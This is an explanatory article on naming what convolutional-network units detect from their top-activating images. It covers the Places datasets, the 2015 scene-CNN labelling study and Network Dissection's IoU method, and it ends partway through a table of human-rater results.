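# Describing what vision-model neurons detect from their top-activating images on Places365

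## How a set of top-activating images is made, and why scene photographs are used

An image-recognition network takes in the pixels of a photograph and outputs a label, such as "bedroom" or "beach". It does this using thousands of small detectors, called units or neurons, and training determines what each one detects. To find out what a unit responds to, researchers often run a large collection of photographs through the network, pick out the few that give the unit its highest values, and look for what they have in common. These few photographs are the unit's top-activating images. If they all contain a table lamp, researchers call the unit a "lamp detector".

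In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) asked people to name what sixty top-activating images had in common. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) still starts from a list of top images, but a vision-language model, which scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, proposes the name. In both cases, the name can only be as good as the list, and making the list involves several choices that papers tend to mention only briefly.

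### Units and activation maps

Most of the networks in this line of work are convolutional. A convolutional layer contains filters, which are small blocks of learned weights. The network slides each filter across the image or the previous layer's output. At every position, it multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds the products, and usually sets negative results to zero. This produces a grid of numbers called an activation map, with high values where the local pattern fits the filter and low or zero values elsewhere. A filter and its map together form a channel, which counts as one unit.

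*CLIP-Dissect*, a 2022 paper by Oikarinen and Weng, follows the common practice of using "neuron" to mean a whole channel, whereas *Feature Visualization*, an article in the online journal Distill, uses it only for a single position in the grid. The channel is the natural unit to name, since a lamp detector should count as one detector whether the lamp is on the left or the right.

Deeper layers have coarser maps, and each value in them depends on a larger patch of the photograph, called its receptive field. In AlexNet, the eight-layer design that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues trained on scenes, the first convolutional layer has 96 units with maps of 55 by 55 values, and the fifth has 256 units with maps of 13 by 13. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, studied VGG-M, a network of similar structure trained on ImageNet, a collection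 of photographs labelled by object. The patches they cut out were 7 pixels wide for the first convolutional layer, enough for an edge or a colour, and 139 pixels wide for the fifth, enough for a dog's face.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) allows a unit to be any function that turns an input into a single number, not only a channel. This includes weighted combinations of neurons and the features of a sparse autoencoder (a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features out of a large set). The procedure stays the same for these units because ranking images requires only one number per image.

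Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, give the usual distinction between local and global explanations of networks. A local explanation accounts for one answer to one input, often with a heat map showing, for example, which pixels led the network to call a picture a bedroom. A global explanation describes the model across inputs, including the purpose of its separate parts. The claim by Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, that unit 13 of a place-classifying network detects table lamps is a global explanation. Top-activating images serve as evidence for such claims. They can look like local explanations because researchers often highlight a region in each picture, but the highlight marks only where the unit was active, not why the network chose its label for that photograph.

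### From a photo collection to a short list

The top-activating images are chosen from a collection called the probing dataset. This can be the network's own training or validation images, a collection with detailed labels, or any photographs from the internet. The top images can only show what the collection contains, and Ji and colleagues warn that limited coverage may skew the resulting hypotheses towards the dataset's biases.

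Oikarinen and Weng measured how much the choice of image collection affects the labels given to units. They tested the final layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where each unit stands for one class, so they could compare each machine-made label with the correct class name. The average similarity between the two (on a scale where 1 is a perfect match) was 0.79 with ImageNet validation images, 0.74 with Broden, a collection with labelled image regions, and 0.73 with CIFAR-100, a set of very small pictures. The network and candidate words were the same in each test. When they measured similarity with a second text encoder, the gap was much wider, with scores of 0.53, 0.39 and 0.37 respectively.

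Next, the program runs every image through the network once and records each unit's activation map, which is a grid of values. For 100,000 images and a layer of 256 units, that makes 25.6 million maps. Grids can't be ranked directly, so the program reduces each map to a single number. Oikarinen and Weng call the rule for doing this a summary function, and allow any that returns one number. In practice, people use either the highest value in the map or the mean of all its values. Networks perform the same two operations internally, where they are called maximum pooling and average pooling. For a window holding 0, 1, 3 and 4, the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives 4 as the result of maximum pooling, and average pooling would give 2.

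The choice can turn a ranking upside down. Take three images whose maps, shortened to four positions, look like this:

| Image | Activation map | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 0, 0, 0 | 9 | 2.25 |
| B | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 6, 5, 0, 0 | 6 | 2.75 |

Ranking the images by maximum activation gives the order A, C, B, while ranking them by mean activation gives B, C, A. Image A might contain one small lamp that activates the unit very strongly, and image B a wall whose texture activates it mildly everywhere. Someone who keeps only the top image would label the unit "lamp" using the maximum and "wallpaper" using the mean, even though the unit and the photographs are the same.

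The contrast is sharper on real maps. A 13-by-13 grid has 169 positions, so an image with a single 9 and zeros elsewhere has a mean of only about 0.05. Ranking by the mean would place it below an image with 0.06 at every position.

Both rules are in current use. Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues (2017) took the maximum in *Places*, the paper that introduced the full Places database. Oikarinen and Weng take the mean, as do Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*. Bykov and colleagues allow either and default to the mean. Some layers need neither rule because each unit already has one value per image. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) examine such a layer, which follows a ResNet's own averaging step.

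There is little evidence on which rule is better. *InterActive* (2016) found that averaging gave higher accuracy where every region of a picture contributes about equally, as in scene recognition, and that the maximum worked better where the objects were small, as in a dataset of bird species. These results measure how well a second classifier performs using a layer's output. When naming units, the maximum would probably favour small objects and the mean would favour surfaces and textures, but the experiment did not test this.

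Once each image has a number, the program sorts the images and keeps the top few. How many it keeps also varies between studies. Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues kept three images per unit, Bau and colleagues showed their human raters 15, and Ji and colleagues keep 20. Rafegas and colleagues instead kept up to 100 image crops, each of which had to reach 70% of the unit's highest activation. They did this because, when they plotted the ranked activations of units in VGG-M, some curves fell steeply after the first few images and others stayed high for almost all images. With a fixed number, the twentieth image may be close to the highest activation for one unit and far below it for another.

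Every unit has 20 top-activating images, even a unit that detects nothing in particular, and a person or a language model asked what those images share will usually find something. Ji and colleagues therefore divide each unit's activation at the 99th percentile of the probing images by its median activation, and set aside units for which this ratio is low.

The last step is to prepare the images for display. A whole photograph of a bedroom contains too many things that a unit might be detecting, so researchers hide the regions where the unit was less active. The program stretches the activation map to the size of the photograph, smoothing between grid points, and masks every area below a threshold. Bau and colleagues set the threshold at the level that only 0.5% of a unit's values exceed, counting all positions in all images. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022),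 which introduced a captioning method named MILAN, uses the 99th percentile and 15 images per unit. The resulting outlines are rough, since each cell of a 13-by-13 map is about 17 pixels across when stretched over a picture 224 pixels wide. This type of display has nonetheless stayed in use through several generations of methods. *NeuronEye* (2026), for example, presents sparse features as rows of top-activating patches with the inactive regions masked.

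Cropping is a stronger version of masking, and it can remove context needed to describe a unit correctly. The MILAN paper describes a unit in a scene network that is active on patches of grass near animals but not on grass without them. Cropping tightly to the active region may remove the animals, leading to the wrong description, "grass". Bai and colleagues likewise criticize FALCON, an earlier method, for relying on crops alone and so missing properties of the whole scene. Their method adds crops of the top images to the probing dataset, keeps the uncropped photographs, and ranks the two together.

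### Places205 and Places365

Much of the early evidence comes from networks trained on Places, a database of scene photographs. Zhou and colleagues took the category list from SUN, an older scene collection, and paired each category with 696 common adjectives to make search queries such as "messy kitchen" and "misty coast". Google Images, Bing Images and Flickr returned about 60 million pictures. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then judged in two rounds whether each picture showed its category. The default answer was "no" in the first round and "yes" in the second, when workers rejected 25.4% of the pictures accepted in the first. That left 7,076,580 labelled pictures.

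To make use of the remaining 53 million, the team trained a classifier on the pictures it had, let it propose candidates for thinly filled categories, and sent those back to the workers, which added about 3 million. After merging near-synonyms and asking workers to separate look-alikes such as "operating room" and "hospital room", they had 10,624,928 images in 434 categories. Researchers mostly work with smaller selections:

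| Selection | Categories | Training images | Training images per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places205 | 205 | 2,448,873 | 5,000 to 15,000 |
| Places365-Standard | 365 | 1,803,460 | 3,068 to 5,000 |
| Places365-Challenge | 365 | about 8 million | more than in Standard |

"Places365" without a suffix normally means the Standard version. The dataset paper and the catalogue of the TensorFlow software library both list 1,803,460 images for it, though Bau and colleagues give 1.6 million. For the validation set, the paper lists 18,250 images (50 per category) and the catalogue lists 36,500 (100 per category), so anyone who uses that set for probing should count the files.

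The adjectives in the search queries made the photographs in Places more varied. For 88 categories that Places shares with ImageNet and SUN, workers looked at a random pair of pictures from each dataset and chose the pair that looked most alike. They picked the SUN pair in 50% of trials, the ImageNet pair in 33%, and the Places pair in 17%. Variety helps when somebody has to guess what a row of photographs shares, because a real resemblance is easier to notice when there are fewer accidental ones.

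### Why scenes

Zhou and colleagues argued for using scenes in their 2014 study because people know what parts to expect in them. A network that learns to recognise faces may well break a face into parts, but these won't necessarily be the eyes, nose and mouth for which people have words. An arbitrary patch of cheek and jaw could work as well, and a researcher would struggle to say whether a unit that responded to it was meaningful. Scenes are made up of things that have names, such as the bed, side table, lamp and walls of a bedroom. These things recur from one kind of scene to another and can appear almost anywhere in the picture. If units inside a scene network respond to objects, people will be able to recognise those objects.

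A network trained on Places was never taught to recognize objects. The workers who built the database judged whole scenes, and it contains no object labels or outlines. A lamp unit in a network trained on ImageNet could come partly from the class "table lamp", but a Places network learns only from the names of places, so its lamp unit must have arisen because lamps help to tell places apart.

Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues compared two copies of AlexNet, one trained on ImageNet and one on Places205. They ran 100,000 held-out images through both and displayed the top three for each unit, with the inactive area masked. In the fifth convolutional layer, the ImageNet copy had more units for parts of objects, such as the heads of dogs and people, while the Places copy had more for beds, chairs and buildings. Three images are weak evidence for naming any single unit, but the difference between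 the two networks fits what each had to learn.

One drawback of scene photographs is that the same objects tend to appear together. Beds usually come with pillows, curtains and lamps, so a unit whose top ten images are all bedrooms might detect any of these objects, or bedrooms in general. Masking narrows the options, but it can't always separate a pillow from the bed it lies on. Scene labels can also be ambiguous. The most accurate Places365 baseline network on the validation images, a VGG, ranked the official label first for 55% of them and in its top five for 85%, but the dataset's makers point out that many of the supposed errors also fit the image.

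### Training data and probing data

"Units on Places365" can mean that the network was trained on Places365 or that somebody searched Places365 for the top images. The training data shapes what the units respond to, while the searched collection limits what an observer gets to see. Papers frequently use Places365 for training only. Oikarinen and Weng label a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 by probing it with Broden. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) takes a DenseNet-161 and an AlexNet, both trained on Places365, and probes 50 random units of each with the validation images of ADE20K, a scene collection with labelled regions. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues had already separated the two roles in 2014, when they trained a network on 205 Places categories and searched about 200,000 other images, roughly half scenes and half objects.

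The dataset used to train a model sometimes also supplies the top-activating images. Zaigrajew and colleagues illustrate each unit with the top three images from the model's training dataset, so their Places365 networks are both trained on Places365 and illustrated with it. This is fine for illustration, but it leaves open whether a unit's name would still fit on photographs from another source. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng advise testing a description on images that weren't used to produce it.

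### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure two different ways a unit's name can fail. Both require a threshold above which the unit counts as active. Precision is the share of images above the threshold that show the named thing. Recall is the share of images showing the named thing that are above the threshold.

Suppose a probing dataset has 1,000 photographs, 60 of which contain a lamp. A unit passes its threshold on 20 photographs, and 15 of those contain a lamp. The name "lamp" then has a precision of 75%, because 15 of the 20 photographs that activate the unit contain a lamp, and a recall of 25%, because only 15 of the 60 photographs with a lamp activate it. A person who looks only at the 20 top images can work out the precision but not the recall, because the other 45 photographs with a lamp are further down the ranking.

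A description can easily reach high precision by being too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng illustrate this with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit is active on the dogs and the cat. "Pet" has perfect precision and recall. "Animal" also has perfect precision, since every active picture shows an animal, but its recall is only 50%. "Dog" is too narrow, with perfect recall but 67% precision. Their paper swaps the two names, because it treats the description as the prediction and the unit's activity as the thing to predict. They therefore use "recall" for the share of active images that show the concept. They say that asking people to judge top-activating images, perhaps the most common test of a description, measures only that share.

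## Sixty images per unit: the 2015 study of a scene-recognition network

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, a 2014 preprint that appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2015, Zhou and colleagues were the first to claim that training on scenes alone produces object detectors, meaning single units that respond to beds, lamps or buildings. They argued that a network tells bedrooms from kitchens mainly by the objects in them, rather than by layout, colour or texture. Their main evidence was the names that paid workers gave to units after looking at each unit's 60 top-activating images.

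The team trained the network, an AlexNet, on Places205, the predecessor of Zhou and colleagues' Places365. They compared it with a second AlexNet that had the same layers but was trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. The scene network's top prediction was the correct type of place for 50.0% of test images. A simple classifier that used the ImageNet network's internal activations was correct for 40.8% of the same images.

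### What the scene network needs in a picture

Before examining single units, the team simplified photographs to find which parts the network needed to recognize a scene. They used correctly classified pictures from SUN, the older scene collection, in which people had outlined and named the objects. A program repeatedly deleted the object whose removal least lowered the score for the correct scene, until the network misclassified the picture. The last correctly classified version shows roughly the minimum the network needs.

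In bedrooms, the bed remained in 87% of cases, the wall in 28% and a window in 21%. Paintings remained in 81% of cases for art galleries, and a carousel in 75% for amusement parks. For bookstores, the 2014 paper gives 96% each for bookcases, books and shelves. Zhou's 2018 doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Representation Learning for Visual Intelligence*, which reports the study again in more detail, instead gives 96%, 68% and 67%, respectively.

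Walls probably drop out early because almost every room has them, whereas a bed identifies the room as a bedroom. These local explanations make it plausible that something inside the network detects beds, but they don't show that a single unit does, since a pattern across hundreds of units could equally represent a bed. To connect objects with units, the team had to find where in a picture each unit responded.

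### Covering the picture patch by patch

They did this by covering small parts of the unit's top images. They made about 5,000 copies of each image, each with a randomised patch of 11 by 11 pixels hiding a different spot. Neighbouring spots were three pixels apart, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels has room for 72 positions in each direction, or 5,184 copies in total.

The team ran every copy through the network and recorded how much the unit's activation differed from its value on the original image. For a unit that detects lamps, a patch over the lampshade should change the activation a lot, while a patch over the carpet should barely change it. The paper calls a plot of the change at each patch position a discrepancy map.

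Lamps appear in different places in different photographs, so the maps don't line up. The team centred each map on the position of the unit's highest activation, then averaged the maps to get the unit's measured receptive field. A diagram in the thesis shows an average of ten top images, which would mean about 50,000 passes through the network for one unit.

The theoretical receptive field, by contrast, follows from the sizes of the filters and the steps between them. It includes every pixel that could affect the unit at all. The measured fields were smaller, and the gap widened with depth (sizes are the side of a square, in pixels):

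| Layer | In theory | Measured, Places network | Measured, ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

The last row, pool5, matters most for what follows. It is the fifth convolutional layer after maximum pooling, which shrinks each map to 6 by 6 values. Each value could in theory depend on a region that nearly fills the photograph, but the region that actually affected it was about 72 pixels wide and covered 14% of the theoretical area, though its size varied a good deal between units.

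Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain why. A pixel near the centre of the field can influence the unit through many paths, while a pixel at the edge has very few. For example, in a network that reads a single row of pixels through five layers of filters, each three positions wide with all weights equal to one, the top unit depends on 11 pixels. The middle pixel has 51 paths to the unit, and each outermost pixel has one. As layers are added, the distribution of influence approaches a bell curve around the centre. The theoretical field grows linearly with the number of layers, but the width of the curve grows only with its square root.

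Luo and colleagues proved this for simplified networks, whereas a trained AlexNet has uneven weights and filters of several sizes. The table still fits their account. The two networks were trained on very different photographs but have almost the same measured sizes, as expected if the architecture largely determines them.

Occlusion has an advantage over stretching an activation map across the photograph, because it changes the picture and measures how the unit's activation changes. It may still miss evidence that is spread out. If a unit responds to a full bookshelf, hiding one book might barely lower its activation, because the others remain visible.

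### What the workers did

The team used the measured receptive fields to mark the active region in each top image, then showed the 60 highest-ranking results for each unit to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers wrote the theme that the images shared, such as "car", "blue" or "vertical lines", and flagged the images that didn't fit it. They then assigned the theme to one of six levels, from simple visual elements to whole scenes.

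Workers could write anything, because the team worried that a fixed list of terms would bias the answers or hide interesting properties. This also let workers name things that no existing dataset labels, such as the top two-thirds of a face. According to the thesis, the team collected three descriptions of each unit, along with a confidence rating. Bau and colleagues' later comparison used the most common description, or the one with the highest confidence rating where the three disagreed.

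As a check, the team mixed in three images on which the unit had strongly negative scores. Workers could submit the task only if they marked all three as misfits. This would catch people who clicked through without looking, but it would be less effective at catching names that were too broad. Someone who wrote "furniture" for a lamp unit could still reject three pictures of mountains.

The six levels differ between the two accounts of the study. The thesis lists simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, and scenes. The 2014 paper separates simple elements from colours, and has "shape" in place of regions and surfaces and object parts. The earlier scheme had no obvious place for a dog's head, which a worker might reasonably have called an object or a shape.

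A unit's precision is the share of its 60 images that the worker accepted as fitting the name. The thesis gives six examples from pool5 of the Places network:

| Unit | Name | Level | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | legs | object part | 96% |
| 76 | ocean | scene | 93% |
| 13 | lamps | object | 84% |
| 112 | pool table | object | 70% |
| 22 | dinner table | scene | 60% |
| 168 | shrubs | object | 54% |

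The thesis's charts of what each layer detects include only units with a precision above 75%, or more than 45 fitting images out of 60. The bottom three units in the table fall below this threshold, which roughly 60% of the units in each layer met.

The level column shows that people used the categories loosely, since a dinner table is listed as a scene. The same person also provided both the name and the score. If the worker looking at unit 22 had written "dining room", more of the images might have fitted, and the unit might have passed without any change in its behaviour.

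Bau and colleagues, who later automated the labelling by matching units to labelled image regions, had new raters check the 2015 names. The raters saw 15 top images for each unit and judged whether a given phrase described most of them. They agreed with the 2015 names for 194 of the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer. That is a higher share than met the 75% criterion, but the test was also easier, since a phrase only had to describe most of the 15 images.

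### Objects in the scene network and its twin

In both networks, early layers had many units for colours and simple elements, and later layers had more for objects and scenes. In conv4 and pool5, a larger share of units responded to objects and whole scenes in the Places network than in the ImageNet network. The ImageNet network had more units for parts of objects, especially around conv4.

In the Places network, several units often detected the same kind of object. Fifteen units in pool5 detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps. Each lamp unit responded most to a particular type of lamp, and the units for people differed in the size of the figures or in what the people were doing. Other things, such as windmills, icebergs, phone booths and waterfalls, had few units each. The thesis charts 52 names for the object units of the Places network and 28 for those of its twin,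 and a few of the names are near-duplicates, such as "plant" and "plants". The thesis uses "object" loosely, since the 52 names include sky, grass, road and water.

The ImageNet network's units reflect the categories it was trained on, which include many animals. Fifteen units detected dogs, and several more detected legs, bodies and other parts of dogs.

The 2014 paper reports that 115 of the 256 units in the Places network's pool5 did not detect objects, which leaves 141 that did. Zhou's later slides, *Understand and Leverage the Internal Representations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, list 151 object detectors in the Places network and 59 in the ImageNet network. Lecturers still teach these two figures, for example in Georgia Tech's *What's going on inside deep networks?*. The difference between 141 and 151 is small compared with the gap between either number and 59.

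About 60% of the units in each layer of both networks passed the precision criterion, so the ImageNet network's units are not harder to name. The networks differ in what the names refer to. Surprisingly, the scene-recognition network had more object detectors, even though it was trained without object labels.

The choice of probing images is unlikely to have produced this contrast by itself. Both networks were tested on the same collection of about 100,000 ImageNet test pictures and 108,000 SUN scenes, and neither had trained on it. The team also ranked the images by the total activation of a whole layer, to see which half of the collection activated each network more strongly. In pool2, an early layer, 55 of the top 100 images for the ImageNet network came from the ImageNet half, compared with 47 for the Places network. In fc7, close to the output, the counts were 78 and 24. So workers naming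 late units were often looking at different sorts of photograph for the two networks. This difference resulted from what the networks had learned, but it may also have nudged the workers towards different sorts of name.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network may have 115 units without an object because it has not finished learning, or because these units represent textures or parts that complement the objects. The thesis adds that the network may combine objects with other kinds of representation.

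### Why lamps and buildings

Zhou and colleagues considered two explanations for why the network developed units for some objects and not others. Those objects might appear most often, or they might help the network tell scenes apart. To test both explanations, they matched the workers' names for the units to SUN's object categories by hand, then used 8,220 SUN images from the same 205 scene categories, with every object outlined and named.

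For the frequency explanation, they counted how often each object occurs in SUN. The correlation between this count and the number of pool5 units that detect the object was 0.54. For the other explanation, they measured how well each object alone identifies each kind of scene, then counted the scene categories for which that object was the most informative. This count had a correlation of 0.84 with the number of units.

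Usefulness accounts for about 71% of the variation in the number of units per object and frequency for about 29%, based on the squared correlations. For example, walls are the most frequent object in SUN, but they appear in so many kinds of room that they do little to identify the room, and far fewer units detected walls than detected buildings.

The two explanations overlap, since an object that never appears can't be useful. A correlation also doesn't show how training produced the pattern, and the object frequencies come from SUN rather than from the Places photographs used to train the network. Still, the network mostly learned to detect objects that identify places.

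### What the 75% leaves out

The study measured precision only on each unit's top 60 images, so its precision figures don't indicate recall. Calculating recall at the same cut-off wouldn't help. If 5,000 of the roughly 208,000 probing images contained a lamp, even a perfect lamp detector would have a recall of only about 1%, because at most 60 of those 5,000 images could be in its top 60.

Measuring recall properly requires a lower threshold and labels for images further down the ranking. Those labels would also reveal false alarms, such as when a unit that responds most strongly to lamps responds half as strongly to bright windows.

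The team's own findings suggest that recall would often be low. If six units each respond to a different type of lamp, each probably misses many lamps of the other types, and "lamp" is too broad a name for any of them. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) dispute the term "object detector" in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs...?* In their example from an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, Monarch butterflies fill 59 of one unit's top 60 places, but the image set contains 1,241 of them.

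Zhou and colleagues also ran a separate test that measured recall. They used the pool5 units to mark out objects in the annotated SUN images, compared the marked areas with outlines people had drawn, and plotted precision against recall for some of the objects. They describe the performance of many units as "very high". This test is better evidence for calling a unit a detector than its top 60 images are, but it can cover only objects that SUN labels, and it was not used to decide which units passed the 75% criterion.

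## Network Dissection: matching units to labelled image regions

Paying people to study sixty images per unit was feasible for one AlexNet, but newer networks can have thousands of units in a single layer. In its test on SUN, the 2015 team compared the regions where units were active with outlines of objects. Once the outlines existed, people didn't have to judge each unit. Two years later, a largely overlapping team turned this kind of comparison into an automatic labelling method called Network Dissection. Bau and colleagues introduced the method, and *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) described it at greater length and added experiments.

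Network Dissection treats each unit as if it roughly outlines one kind of thing in photographs. A program compares the regions each unit outlines with labelled regions for more than a thousand concepts, then names the unit after the concept that matches best.

### The Broden dataset

This only works with photographs in which somebody has already marked what is where. The team built such a collection by merging five existing ones and called it Broden, for "broadly and densely labeled dataset". According to the slides of Bau and colleagues, it has 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts:

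| Type of concept | Concepts | Average images per concept | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | ADE |
| Object | 584 | 491 | ADE, Pascal-Context |
| Part | 234 | 854 | ADE, Pascal-Part |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | OpenSurfaces |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | Describable Textures Dataset |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | a program |

The counts for each type add up to 1,376, presumably because some words belong to more than one type. "Skyscraper", for example, is both an object and a scene. Scene and texture labels apply to a whole image, while the others mostly apply to individual pixels.

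A pixel can have several labels at once. In Broden, a pixel that Pascal-Part labels "left front cat leg" has the labels "cat" and "leg", plus a colour such as "black". The team merged synonyms, ignored distinctions such as left and right, and kept only labels with at least ten images.

Network Dissection probes every network with the Broden dataset, so networks trained on Places and networks trained on ImageNet are tested on the same images.

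### From activation maps to a label

Network Dissection starts with the same steps as displaying top images. The program runs every image in Broden through the network and finds the threshold that only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations exceed. In the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet (conv5), each unit produces a 13 by 13 map of activations for each of the 63,305 images. That is about 10.7 million activations per unit, of which about 53,000 exceed the threshold.

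The program enlarges the maps to the size of the labelled pictures, and all pixels that reach the threshold then form the unit's region. Many pictures have no region because the unit never reaches its threshold in them.

The program then compares the unit's regions with the labelled pixels for each of the 1,197 concepts. For a layer of 256 units, that makes 306,432 pairings. The program scores each pairing by its intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the regions and the concept share divided by the total area they cover.

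Suppose a unit's region covers 100 pixels of a photograph, a lamp covers 80, and 20 pixels belong to both. Together they cover 100 + 80 − 20 = 160 pixels, so the IoU is 20/160 = 0.125. Bau and colleagues showed a lamp unit with a similar score of 0.12 in their conference talk.

That unit's score, however, comes from the whole dataset. The program adds up the shared pixels from all the images, adds up the combined pixels, and only then divides:

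IoU = (sum of shared pixels) / (sum of combined pixels)

Imagine two more photographs. One has no lamp, but the unit is active on 60 pixels of a bright window. The other has a 120-pixel lamp that the unit misses. The shared total is still 20, but the combined total rises to 160 + 60 + 120 = 340, so the IoU falls to 0.059. False alarms and misses both lower the score, even in photographs that would never appear among the top images.

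Not every image in Broden has every type of label, so the sums for a concept include only images with at least one label of that concept's type. Otherwise, a unit that detects stripes would score lower for responding to striped objects in images without texture labels.

Finally, each unit takes the concept with its highest IoU as its label, and counts as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04. Network Dissection rates a whole layer by its number of unique detectors, meaning the distinct concepts among its detectors, so six units that detect grass add only one to the total.

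### How loose a cut-off of 0.04 is

For the 100-pixel region and the 80-pixel lamp, seven shared pixels are enough to pass, since 7/173 is just over 0.04. The unit would count as a lamp detector even though 93% of its region lies outside the lamp and it misses 91% of the lamp's pixels.

Very different units can also have the same IoU. Precision and recall can be calculated over pixels as well as images. Over pixels, precision is the share of the unit's region that lies on lamps, and recall is the share of all lamp pixels that fall inside the region. The three measures are related by 1/IoU = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1. A unit with a precision of 100% and a recall of 4% has an IoU of 0.04, and so does a unit for which both are 7.7%. The first unit would be active only on lamps, though it would cover few lamp pixels, while the second would be active mostly on other things.

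A unit can score low because the concept covers far more pixels than the unit's region, which covers about 0.5% of all pixels. If a concept fills an eighth of all the pixels compared, the highest possible IoU is 0.5/12.5, or 0.04, and no unit can pass. Colours are close to this limit. Every pixel has one of eleven colour names, so an average colour covers about 9% of the pixels and allows an IoU of at most about 0.055.

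This may help to explain how the labels changed when Zhou and colleagues varied the activation threshold. With looser thresholds, more units received labels for colours, textures and large regions. For example, a unit that detected paintings and one that detected horses both matched "brown" best. With thresholds tighter than 0.5%, the method found fewer objects. A Network Dissection label therefore describes a unit's strongest responses, as a row of top images does, but it draws on many more responses.

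The 0.04 threshold requires little overlap, but it is well above chance. If the unit's region were scattered at random, its expected IoU with any concept would be at most about 0.005. However, the program picks the best of 1,197 concepts, so each unit has many opportunities to partially match one.

The team published scores for every unit in some of its networks. MIT CSAIL's *102/256 units covering 64 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* lists the conv5 units of an AlexNet during its training on Places. The highest-scoring unit, at 0.19, detects cars. Only 16 of the 102 detectors reach 0.10, and 60 score 0.06 or less after rounding. Thirty-five detect textures such as "grid" and "chequered". MIT CSAIL's *88/256 units covering 29 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, which appears to show the same network earlier in training, has almost as many detectors but fewer than half as many concepts. Ten of its units detect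 grass and at least nine detect sky.

Bau and colleagues defend the cut-off by pointing out that changing it would alter the number of detectors in every network but not the networks' ranking. This is a reasonable defence for comparing networks, but it doesn't help determine whether unit 50, with an IoU of 0.05, really detects houses.

### Networks trained on Places and on ImageNet

The 2015 study had found more object detectors in a network trained on scenes than in its twin trained on objects. Network Dissection made it possible to repeat the comparison without the workers who had named those units, and on larger networks. Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, counted the object detectors in the last convolutional layer of four networks:

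| Network | Training data | Units that detect objects | Distinct objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet | Places365 | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet-152 | Places365 | 774 | 84 |

For AlexNet, the scene network has more object-detecting units and detects more kinds of object. Its lead is smaller than the 151 to 59 in Zhou's slides about the human-named units, but the scene network there was trained on Places205. For ResNet-152, which is much deeper, the scene network detects more kinds of object but has fewer object-detecting units. The paper's statement that more object detectors emerge from training on Places is therefore true of ResNet-152 only if all units that detect the same object are counted as one.

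In both networks trained on ImageNet, the most common detector was for dogs. In the Places networks, it was for water in AlexNet and for airplanes in ResNet-152. Like the 2015 study, Zhou and colleagues attribute the greater variety of detectors in scene networks to the usefulness of objects for recognising places.

Broden's vocabulary may also favour the Places networks. All of its scene labels and many of its object labels come from ADE, a collection of scene photographs. ImageNet has separate classes for many breeds of dog, so a network trained on it might have one unit for terriers and another for hounds. If Broden labels both as "dog", the two units count as detecting one distinct object.

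Retraining gives more direct evidence that the training images shape what units detect. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continued training it on Places365. A unit that had detected white dogs became a waterfall detector, and two other dog units began detecting horses and cows, which appear in scenes such as pastures. Of the 256 units in conv5, 139 kept their labels. Among the 117 that changed, the old and new concepts had a similar shape in 47 cases, a similar texture in 31 and similar colours in 18. Retraining seems to have adapted existing detectors to patterns that looked alike, even when the objects had little else in common.

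Networks trained without human labels had fewer object detectors. AlexNets trained on tasks such as solving picture puzzles or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame had mostly texture detectors. MIT CSAIL's *48/256 units covering 21 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* lists the units of the sound network, including at least eight for "banded". A network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, because its input contained no colour.

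Comparisons between different architectures are less reliable. Zhou and colleagues rank ResNet first for unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, but acknowledge that the count may favour large networks. The size of the activation maps also affects the results, because a coarse map produces a blocky outline, which lowers the IoU even if the unit responds to the right object. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) used Broden to study how well units outline concepts, both singly and in combination. They found that GoogLeNet's last layer, whose maps are 7 by 7, did worse than VGG's, whose maps are 14 by 14, but that an earlier GoogLeNet layer with 14-by-14 maps did better than VGG's.

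### What human raters accepted

Bau and colleagues tested whether the automatic labels made sense to people by extending their check of the 2015 names for the AlexNet trained on Places205. They kept only the units whose human-written name the first raters had accepted, which left 194 in conv5.

A second group then judged both kinds of label in the same way, from 15 top images per unit, without knowing whether a person or the program had produced each phrase:

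| Layer | Human-written labels accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 82% | 59% |
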